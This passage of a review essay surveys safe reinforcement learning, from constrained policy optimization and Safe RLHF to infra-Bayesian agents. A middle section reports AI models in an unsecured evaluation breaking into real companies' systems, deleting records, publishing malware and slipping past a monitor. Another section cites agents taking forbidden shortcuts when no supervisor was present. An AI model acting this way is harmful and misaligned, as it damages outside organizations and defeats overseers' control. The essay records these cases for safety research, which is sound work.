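This accounting works because later earnings can make up for a loss, but they can't make up for a patient's injury. It also gets harder when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the default policy may not rebuild the budget immediately. For example, if a new policy takes a warehouse robot to a far corner, the robot earns nothing on its way back, even under the old policy.

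### A limit on average harm

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step, separate from the reward. The aim is to

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is policy π's expected total reward in an episode, J_c is its expected total cost, and d is a limit that the designers choose. The usual way to solve this is to combine the two into

J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is an adjustable price on harm. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

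λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c(π) − d))

Suppose the limit d is 25 unsafe steps per episode, the penalty weight λ starts at 1, and the step size η is 0.01. If the policy averages 60 unsafe steps per episode, λ rises to 1.35. If the next policy averages 15, λ falls to 1.25.

A fixed penalty is simpler than an adjustable one, but nobody knows in advance which value will meet a given limit. Suppose a robot can take a fast route that earns 10 points with 50 unsafe steps, or a slow one that earns 6 with none. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps, the best policy takes each route half the time and earns 8 points on average. With a fixed penalty, the robot always takes the fast route if the penalty per unsafe step is below 0.08, and always takes the slow one if it is above 0.08. An adjustable penalty λ can hover around 0.08 during training, so that the resulting policies average close to 25 unsafe steps.

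A robot can meet a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode on average and still take 50 in half of its episodes. An agent that takes none in 39 episodes out of 40 and is unsafe at all 1,000 steps of the other also averages 25. Designers can instead limit the probability of a bad episode, or the average number of unsafe steps in the worst episodes, but the work that brought this constrained formalism into deep learning mostly limited the average over all episodes.

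### Constrained policy optimization and Safety Gym

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced what it describes as the first policy search method to guarantee that neural network policies satisfy a cost constraint throughout training. At each update, the method (CPO) uses samples from the current policy to estimate how small changes would affect reward and cost, then makes the change it expects to increase reward most while keeping cost within the limit. The guarantee is approximate, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it "near-constraint satisfaction".

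Joshua Achiam, who led that work, then helped test it on harder problems. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, compared several methods on Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The table shows averages relative to PPO trained without any constraint. PPO and TRPO are both standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

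| Method | Task reward | Excess over the limit | Unsafe steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO has the stronger theory but broke the limit in nearly all of these environments, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. The simpler Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but earned much less reward. With a four-legged robot, they earned less than 6% of what unconstrained PPO did, so their good safety record there came partly from barely doing the task.

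Even a fully compliant training run could include 250,000 unsafe steps, because the simpler robots trained for 10,000 episodes (10 million steps) and the limit allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Ray and colleagues concede that standard methods that keep no memory of past experience must keep having accidents to learn about them. That is acceptable in a simulator, but they expected developers to start training agents directly in the real world because human behavior is hard to simulate.

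*CSPO* (2026) proves that its updates reduce a violation once the violation is large enough. Because this guarantee applies only after the limit has been broken, it is too weak for a robot working beside a person.

### A harm constraint on a language model

Ray and colleagues also suggested learning cost functions from human data, as others were already doing with rewards. Dai, Pan and colleagues did this for a language model in *Safe RLHF* (2023). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training against a reward model. Safe RLHF draws directly on earlier theory. Dai and colleagues present it as the first method to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning, and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) traces their training algorithm to the Safety Gym paper.

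The method works as follows:

1. People compare answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also label each answer safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm.
2. One network learns a helpfulness reward from these judgments, and another learns a cost that is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.
3. Reinforcement learning raises the reward while a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight on the cost.

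Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They found this hard to guarantee, so they constrained the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. Suppose 90 answers in 100 have a cost of −2 and the other 10 have a cost of 15. The average is −0.3, so the model can meet the constraint even though a tenth of its answers are harmful.

Safe RLHF was applied in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for new prompts that produced harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. The new prompts probably account for some of this improvement. A comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, judged by GPT-4, gives better evidence for the multiplier. Weights that were too high or too low sacrificed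 one goal for the other, and even the moderate ones improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

The cost model classified about 96% of test answers correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. A policy could therefore satisfy the constraint by finding harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scored as safe, just as a policy can overoptimize a reward model.

Several successors address other weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and adds one. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) addresses the memory and computation needed to train three models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026)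 leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

Developers can separate helpfulness from safety without constrained reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama 2 already used separate models for different qualities, with weights that developers set by hand. Safe RLHF took its explicit limit, and the multiplier that enforces it, from constrained reinforcement learning. It had little need for safe exploration, because a harmful answer during training goes to a scoring model or a paid reviewer rather than a customer. Safe exploration matters again when a language model can use tools, since its mistakes may then affect other people's computers.

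### What the guarantees require

These methods rely, to different degrees, on a safe starting policy, safety violations that the learner can observe, and a way to start again after a mistake. SafeOpt needs at least one safe setting, and a conservative bandit needs a default that already works. In both, the learner sees a reward after each trial, and one trial doesn't affect the conditions of the next. Safety Gym reports every unsafe step and rearranges the environment for each new episode.

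| Requirement | Robots | Simulated agents | Language model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy at the start | Often: engineers have already tuned a controller | Seldom, but accidents harm nobody | Partly: declining a task is usually safe, but stopping halfway may not be |
| Observable costs | Partly: sensors register collisions but not all damage | Yes | Seldom: a model or a person has to estimate them |
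| Resets | Partly: someone can carry the robot back but may not be able to repair what it broke | Yes | Yes in a sealed sandbox, but only for some actions outside it |

Agents that defer to a mentor, such as the one in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), are designed to work without resets. Another approach allows an agent to enter only states from which it can return. An assistant that followed this rule strictly could never send an email. Ray and colleagues reject the rule as a general definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

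### Resets for agents that use tools

So far, developers of tool-using agents have mostly tried to make mistakes reversible instead of proving that exploration is safe. *Planarian* (2026) explains that agents increasingly solve hard problems by trying several plans and learning from the failures, and that the software around them must be able to undo each attempt's effects. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a memory of what went wrong so the agent doesn't repeat it.

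Much of this work comes from database engineering. *POLAR* (2026) describes agents that prepare a compensating action for each step and run these actions in reverse order if something fails, a pattern that dates from 1987. It criticizes this pattern because people can check the recovery only after it has happened. The work also has some connection to reinforcement learning research. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions by reversibility and cites earlier work on learning to reset and on penalizing side effects.

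*Revisable by Design* (2026) shows a limit of this approach. Software can always delete the latest part of an agent's context, but it can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. Reading a file changes nothing and some changes are exactly reversible, but others have no remedy or only a prohibitively expensive one. *Learning to Undo* (2025) reports that adding rollback to reinforcement learning cut catastrophic actions by over 99%, and contrasts this with methods that guarantee safety by expanding a safe set cautiously. But rollback can't help with the catastrophes that matter most, because they can't be reversed.

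Research on how language model agents explore also depends on restarts. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) trained agents in three simulated worlds to investigate their surroundings before acting, and found that this improved their performance. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds and found that they explored too little. When no supervisor was present to punish them, they immediately took a forbidden shortcut and never found the safe route. Larger models were no better at finding it.

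In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), agents received a warning with no explanation whenever they did something dangerous, and reflected on these warnings between rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a median of zero warnings in all five environments, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in four. When the agents reflected on reward alone, they learned to exploit the reward in one environment where their original behavior had been safe. The warnings helped, but agents had to do something dangerous to receive them, so the method is acceptable only where the danger isn't real.

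### When the sandbox was open

In 2026, several incidents at Anthropic tested the assumption that developers can undo whatever an agent does in a sandbox. The company regularly tests its models' capabilities by asking them to break into fictional computer systems. It runs these tests without the safeguards on its released products, a practice that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

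Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which models' exploration was not contained. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and the models broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic reports that one model deleted a company's records and another published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

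None of the models was running a safe exploration algorithm, so the incidents don't refute any of the theorems, but they show what can happen when developers rely on resets instead of a guarantee. Deleting the test machines would have undone everything inside the sandbox, but it couldn't have retrieved data that a model had taken from a real company.

Nobody was observing the costs either. When Anthropic contacted the first affected organizations, the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic didn't discover a January incident until August. It later tested whether a new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have caught the incidents. The monitor missed the one involving the malicious software because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. In a constrained Markov decision process, by contrast, the cost is a fixed function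 of what happens, so an agent's reasoning can't change how an event is scored.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, saying the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that claim about their beliefs. It now says the models reasoned in a biased way about evidence that their surroundings were real, and acted recklessly. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model that had published the malicious software still took harmful actions unless the evidence was unambiguous.

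Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and didn't find a single cause. The biased reasoning didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, which counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis that training in resettable environments taught the models that mistakes have no lasting consequences. This doesn't rule out a similar explanation for the recklessness.

Better configuration would have prevented these four incidents, but containment can fail in other ways. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown vulnerability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, reported by UK AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

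Newer models do better but still need containment. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since tightened its test environments and added monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen. In its tests, the monitors reliably caught these behaviors. Blocking a dangerous action is closer to what SafeOpt does than restoring a backup afterward, but a theorem limits SafeOpt's chance of ever allowing an unsafe trial, while the evidence for the monitors comes from tests.

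## Infra-Bayesianism: planning for the worst case when every model is wrong

SafeOpt keeps its trials safe only if payoffs change as smoothly as its designers assume. Most guarantees for learners also assume realizability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a theory that weakens this assumption. Its hypotheses can describe only part of the world, and the learner plans for the worst that the undescribed part might do.

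### How a Bayesian learner can stay wrong

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability, and shifts probability toward the hypotheses that best predict what it observes. A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true hypothesis any probability above zero, and the learner's predictions about what it will observe then eventually become accurate. Gelb (2025) uses coin flips in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* to show what can happen when the prior has no grain of truth.

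Suppose the learner assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. After n flips with h heads, the probability it gives to heads on the next flip is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the learner's estimate settles at 1/2, which is a reasonable approximation. But if the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the estimate never settles. After ten runs, the learner has seen 341 heads and 682 tails, so it gives heads a probability of 33%. The next 1,024 flips all come up heads, and the learner needs 341 of them to get back to 50%. The same thing happens in every later run, so a learner that always predicts the likelier side is wrong about a third of the time. Predicting a repeat of the last flip would be wrong only once per run.

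A richer set of hypotheses would solve this particular puzzle, but Gelb argues that no set is rich enough in general, because an agent can't hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. An AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world, so a complete model of the world would include a complete model of the system. Other agents cause the same difficulty. If a predictor called Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob.

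One commenter on the article doubted that learning requires such exact models. Suppose a hidden function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every two points are linked, or the size of the largest group in which no two are. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks in general. But a learner that can choose the network can identify the function by submitting 1,000 points with every pair linked, because the first function would return 1,000 and the second would return 1. Another commenter accepted this but considered such cases contrived, and thought it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that was feasible to learn and contained an exact description of the universe.

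*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a version with two learners. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. But a strategy that does well against everything in H may not be in H, and if Bob uses such a strategy, none of Alice's hypotheses describes it. Finding a general and natural class that avoids this is still an open problem.

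### Credal sets and the maximin rule

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis uses a credal set instead of a single probability distribution. The idea comes from the theory of imprecise probabilities, which *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) describes as having "a long pedigree".

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces credal sets with a classic puzzle about two urns. The first contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People usually value a bet that pays $100 less when the ball comes from the second urn, whichever color they bet on. No single probability of red can explain this. If a bet on red from the second urn is worth less than $50, red must have a probability below 50%, so a bet on black should be worth more than $50.

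A credal set can explain it. Suppose the probability of red from the second urn may be anything from 40% to 60%. The maximin rule values each action by its worst case and picks the action with the highest value:

maxₐ min_P E_P[r(a, y)]

where P ranges over the credal set, y is the outcome and r is the reward. A bet on red is then worth $40, because red might have a probability of 40%, and a bet on black is also worth $40, because red might have a probability of 60%. Tossing a fair coin to decide which color to bet on raises the guarantee to $50, whatever the urn contains. A Bayesian never gains by randomizing like this.

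Credal sets also allow a hypothesis to be true without being complete. Suppose a process too complicated to model produces the odd-numbered coin flips in a sequence, and each even-numbered flip copies the one before it. A Bayesian needs a hypothesis about the whole sequence, but an infra-Bayesian can use the hypothesis that each even flip copies the previous one, with no constraint on the odd flips. If offered even-money bets, the infra-Bayesian agent can learn to bet on the even flips and decline the others.

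Infra-Bayesianism still needs a form of realizability, because its theorems require one of the agent's hypotheses to be true. This requirement is much easier to meet, since a hypothesis that allows everything is always true. But such a hypothesis guarantees very little, so designers still have to supply hypotheses that are both true and informative.

### The bet against Omega

Gelb gives an example in which the Bayesian loses money. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer has a 50% chance of being yes. Omega, who is good at predicting both the true answers and what the player will say, chooses which question to ask. The player may decline to bet, or may answer and win $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong.

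Bob, a Bayesian, has a probability distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice of question, and assumes that nothing he says affects either. Whichever question Omega asks, at least one of the two replies seems to him at least 50% likely to be right. He therefore expects to make at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05, so he always bets. Suppose he plans to say yes to both questions.

| True answers | Probability | Question Omega asks | Result for Bob |
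|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 25% | Either | Wins $1.10 |
| Yes, no | 25% | The second | Loses $1 |
| No, yes | 25% | The first | Loses $1 |
| No, no | 25% | Either | Loses $1 |

On average, Bob's result per round is

¼ × $1.10 − ¾ × $1 = −$0.475

The same thing happens with any other fixed pair of replies, because Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set containing every distribution Bob might have chosen. For any pair of replies she could give, there is a distribution in the set under which Omega asks the question she gets wrong. Betting therefore has a negative worst case, while declining is worth zero, so she declines.

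The example depends on how well Omega predicts. If Ingrid could answer by tossing a coin that Omega couldn't foresee, each reply would be right half the time, and betting would earn 5 cents a round. Bob would stop betting after enough losses if his prior included the hypothesis that his replies are linked to which question Omega asks, though Gelb regards this as an odd view of cause and effect. With a credal set, Ingrid doesn't have to think of that hypothesis in advance.

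### An update that keeps to the plan

When a Bayesian learns something, it drops the possibilities that the observation rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Updating every distribution in a credal set this way can make an agent abandon its best plan.

Suppose a market trader thinks a day is equally likely to be dry or wet. The trader has two models of the customers and no basis for saying which is more likely. On a wet day, the trader can sell umbrellas or soup.

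| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings if dry | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Earnings if wet, selling umbrellas | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Earnings if wet, selling soup | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average over both kinds of weather, planning on umbrellas | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Average over both kinds of weather, planning on soup | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Before dawn, umbrellas are the better plan because they guarantee 3 and soup guarantees only 2. If it then rains and the trader stops considering dry days, soup guarantees 4 and umbrellas only 2, so the trader switches to soup, even though the original plan already allowed for rain.

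The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by carrying forward the value of the ruled-out branches. It represents each model as an affine measure, which consists of a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and an offset b. The value it gives to a payoff f is

λ·E_μ[f] + b

When the agent observes an event L, it restricts μ to the outcomes in L and changes the offset to

b + λ·E_μ[payoff where L is false, and 0 where L is true]

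When it rains, model 1 gets an offset of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and model 2 gets an offset of 0. Umbrellas are then worth 5 + 1 = 6 under model 1 and 0 + 3 = 3 under model 2, while soup is worth 7 and 2. These values are the same as before dawn, so the trader still chooses umbrellas. The trader then rescales everything, which doesn't change the order of the options. If there is only one model, the offset is the same for every option and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

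The agent's beliefs therefore depend on its payoffs, unlike a Bayesian's. For example, a trader who sees that it is raining still takes account of what a dry day would have earned. Without this dependence, the agent can't be relied on to carry out the plan it judged best.

### What the regret theorems guarantee

Kosoy turned these ideas into a bandit problem. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcomes to every arm. In each round the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees the outcome. After T rounds,

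Regret = T·V − (expected total reward)

where V is the highest reward per round that the learner could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis. This is a modest standard. A learner can have no regret even though another arm would have paid more, as long as it earned what it could have guaranteed.

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema along separate roads. The total number of trips is stable on average, but their split depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. Suppose each light has a 60-second cycle. If both roads get 30 seconds of red, every resident waits 7.5 seconds on average. With 20 seconds of red on the beach road and 40 on the cinema road, beachgoers wait 3.3 seconds on average and cinemagoers 13.3. The uneven setting is worse in the worst case, where everyone goes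 to the cinema.

Stochastic bandit methods don't apply here, because the same light setting doesn't produce the same traffic from day to day. Adversarial bandit methods don't apply either, because there are infinitely many settings and a small change in one might abruptly change drivers' behavior. The regret of Kosoy's algorithm still grows roughly as √T, because the hypothesis only has to describe the total number of trips, which is stable.

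*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to decisions over several steps, as long as the world restarts after each episode. One example is a household robot that can predict how objects will move but not how people will behave. Appel and Kosoy explain that the modest standard is necessary because, on some problems, a learner compared with the best action in hindsight would unavoidably have regret that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Under the modest standard, the learner can still benefit when conditions are better than the worst case. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret against all of them gets at least about as much reward as the most favorable one guarantees.

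For a world with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, their regret bound is roughly H·√(S³·A·T), compared with an earlier bound of roughly H²·(S·A·T²)^(1/3). With 10 states, 5 actions and a million 10-step episodes, the bound falls from about 3.7 million to 0.7 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar rate.

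Kosoy and Pathak have since found an efficient algorithm for a special case of the bandit problem. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the arm to the average outcome. In a first version of the algorithm, the learner keeps a region of the arm-and-outcome combinations that it considers possible, and repeats the following steps:

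1. If it has no plausible outcome for some arm, choose that arm. Otherwise, choose the arm with the best worst case among its plausible outcomes.
2. Play the arm n times and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the region, enlarge the region to include it.

The learner enlarges the region only a few times, because each enlargement increases its volume by a constant factor. It never has to learn about outcomes the adversary never uses. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is roughly n + T/√n, so over a million rounds the best choice is n = 10,000, which gives regret of about 20,000. A second version stops playing an arm as soon as the outcomes are surprising enough, which reduces regret to roughly √T, or about 1,000.

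They also prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by lists of probabilities that add up to 1) instead of a ball, or if the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). In these cases, unless P = NP, even a learner that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the arm with the best guarantee. In another case, finding that arm is easy but learning the hypothesis is still hard.

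*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without probabilities. A hypothesis gives a set of possible answers for each input. For example, the laws of physics limit how far a car can move in the next second but don't determine what the driver will do. The learner also predicts a set, and makes a mistake if its set excludes the answer that occurs or includes one that the true hypothesis rules out. Over N predictions, the worst-case number of mistakes for any class of hypotheses either stays constant, grows roughly as √N or grows in proportion to N.

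Learning which answers to leave open can take many mistakes. With a million candidate rules, the spam filter made at most 19 errors. In the ambiguous setting, a million hypotheses can force 999,999 mistakes, given enough rounds. This happens, for instance, when each hypothesis requires the answer 1 for one particular input and allows either 0 or 1 for all the others.

None of these theorems covers traps, because no action in their settings does lasting damage. The learners plan for the worst only within a hypothesis and are optimistic about which hypothesis is true, so their worst-case planning does not ensure that they avoid traps. Kosoy and Pathak's first algorithm is designed to try any arm it has no information about, which could be disastrous in a world with fatal actions. The agent in Kosoy's earlier work on delegation avoids traps, but only with the help of an advisor.

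### The first working agent

Until 2026, infra-Bayesianism was almost entirely theory. That year, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they present as its first proof-of-concept implementation in reinforcement learning, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. A credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but a worst case can always be found at one of its corners. The agent therefore stores only the corners, and updating never adds new ones. It works out the worst case for each policy on a finite list and follows the policy whose worst case is best.

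The agent can average its hypotheses using prior probabilities, as a Bayesian would, or assign them no probabilities and plan for whichever is worst. When Aryal and colleagues had it use only prior probabilities, its behavior in four two-armed bandits matched a Bayesian agent's exactly.

The next test had two arms and an unknown process that could change their payoffs every round. The first arm paid 1 with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had kept paying more, since an adversary might be luring it there. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of payoffs, so some chose the first arm and risked averaging only 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian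 who considered all the permitted combinations equally likely would also have chosen the second arm.

They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses the agent's choice in advance. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns an average of 10α dollars and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 55%. The agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. But it already knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so there was no ambiguity and the worst case was the same as the average. The agent succeeded because, in its model, payoffs depend on its policy. An agent that maximized average reward with the same model would have done equally well.

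### The trap bandit

The most informative experiment also had two arms. One gave a reward of 1 with 70% probability, the other with 30% probability. In a safe world, these were the only payoffs. In a risky world, the agent also occasionally lost 1,000 points when it pulled the 70% arm. The published regret figures imply a 1% chance of this loss per pull and runs of 100 rounds.

The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior about which arm gave better rewards but, unlike the Bayesian agents, assigned no probabilities to "safe" and "risky". Some of the Bayesian agents chose greedily, and others used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true.

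| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Prior probability of "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
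| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

An agent that kept pulling the trapped arm until something went wrong would have a catastrophe in about 63% of risky runs. The Bayesians with the bad prior did no better. With a correct prior, the greedy Bayesian did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent.

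Caution led to high regret in the mostly safe worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm gave more points and then avoided it. The two arms differ by 0.4 points a round, so its median regret of 39.6 means that it chose the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100.

The Bayesians did so badly only because they were very confident as well as wrong. If a world is risky with probability p, pulling the trapped arm yields 0.7 − 10p on average, which exceeds the other arm's 0.3 only when p is below 4%. A Bayesian with a 10% prior on the world being risky would soon have stopped pulling it. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that nobody has to choose this prior, which is valuable when there is no evidence to base it on.

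The experiment doesn't test the problem that motivated the theory, because the misled Bayesian's hypotheses included the truth. It considered the risky world possible, and only its probabilities were bad. The infra-Bayesian agent was protected because its designers had put the risky world on its list. If they had left it out, the agent would have had no reason to avoid the trapped arm. The "trap" is also milder than usual, because an agent that falls into it loses points but keeps playing.

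Aryal and colleagues say their agent handles only finite sets of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, in problems without lasting states. Large hypothesis classes, continuous states and neural networks remain open problems. The researchers describe work on decisions over several steps as partly under way. They note that their regret bounds are still linear, so the average regret per step need not shrink to zero.

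### What robust reinforcement learning already does

Reinforcement learning has had a way to plan for the worst case since at least 2005, the robust Markov decision process. Each action has a set of possible transition probabilities, and the agent chooses the policy that does best against the worst of them. Appel and Kosoy's approach starts from this model.

The main difference is how the agent learns. According to Appel and Kosoy, most such work trains the agent in a simulator and assumes that reality lies within a fixed distance of it. That requires a good simulator, which might be available for a factory robot but not for an agent that deals with the public. In their framework, the agent learns the sets from experience in the real environment. Infra-Bayesian agents can also use hypotheses in which the world responds to their policy, which robust decision processes usually leave out.

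The experiments don't show how much these differences matter. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesian agents, not with a robust reinforcement learning agent. In the test with changing payoffs, any method that maximized the worst case would have picked the second arm. A better test would be a multi-step problem in which a robust agent abandons its plan, as the trader did, and an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't.

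### Whether any of this will reach language models

In 2025, the researcher Abram Demski proposed on the AI Alignment Forum that people should develop safer kinds of AI for companies to switch to, and mentioned scaling up infra-Bayesianism as one possible route. A commenter replied that any version able to compete with language models would probably be a modest change to how developers fine-tune them, or to the software around them, that encouraged them to generalize cautiously. The commenter said few of the theorems would survive this, leaving only a general pessimism about uncertainty, and doubted that results for environments without traps had much to do with making a language model agent safe.

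Kosoy answered that she did not usually consider making language model agents safer a viable route to aligned AI. Her best guess at a viable route was Physicalist Superimitation, a candidate alignment protocol from her own research program. She thought researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which approaches are promising, and she compared such a theory to information theory, which engineers can use to design communication systems. She declined to discuss rough-and-ready versions of infra-Bayesianism in public because she thought spreading such ideas could be hazardous.

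Part of the disagreement was about time. The commenter assumed, for the sake of argument, that only two years might be left. Kosoy thought that more than 15 were left, more likely than not, and didn't expect any method to make much difference within two. Demski was less pessimistic than the commenter about new designs, and speculated that some neural architectures close to current ones could plan with an explicit model of the world and be easier to inspect.

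So far, the commenter's prediction looks right for language models. Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism is a general form of pessimism of this sort that uses a penalty instead of credal sets. But this is weak evidence against Kosoy's position, because she wasn't proposing to improve current language models. Her claim is harder to test, since it concerns a theory that doesn't exist yet.

### CORAL and the learning-theoretic agenda

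Infra-Bayesianism is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that could eventually support proofs about alignment methods. Kosoy leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), directs AI research at ALTER and is a doctoral student at the Technion. The doctoral research and the work for both organizations are the same project.

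*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's request for funding, lists three main areas of work. The first is how learners exploit the fact that the world is built from reusable parts, which might explain why deep learning generalizes or lead to competitive alternatives with stronger guarantees. The second is agents that reason about their own thinking, where the agenda places the problem of traps. The third is situations with several agents, where CORAL hopes infra-Bayesianism can get around the difficulty that Alice and Bob faced.

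At the time of the request, the group consisted of Kosoy and Appel, who had spent about $400,000 over the previous year. The money came from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. Kosoy wanted to hire a third researcher, but the request raised no money. Pathak has since published as a member of CORAL, with support from ARIA and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

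AI systems now do some of the group's mathematics. Kosoy and Pathak proved the hardness results and a T^(2/3) regret bound mostly themselves, then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T. Someone in the 2025 discussion had already argued that even research with no practical prospects for decades could be worth doing now, because future AI researchers could take it up.

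## What separates informative toy models from uninformative ones

The theorems of infra-Bayesianism are demanding, but there is no sign that they have guided the training of a language model. The derivation of direct preference optimization takes only a few lines of algebra, and Meta used the method for Llama 3. Mathematical depth therefore doesn't explain which toy models have been useful to developers. The table compares the seven lines of work on other points.

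| Line of work | Key assumption | Can developers check it? | Quantity in the theorem, and whether anyone can measure it | Tests so far | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizers | The base policy seldom does harm, and the proxy omits only harms | Only with an enormous number of trials | Average hidden cost: no | Three games | Vocabulary |
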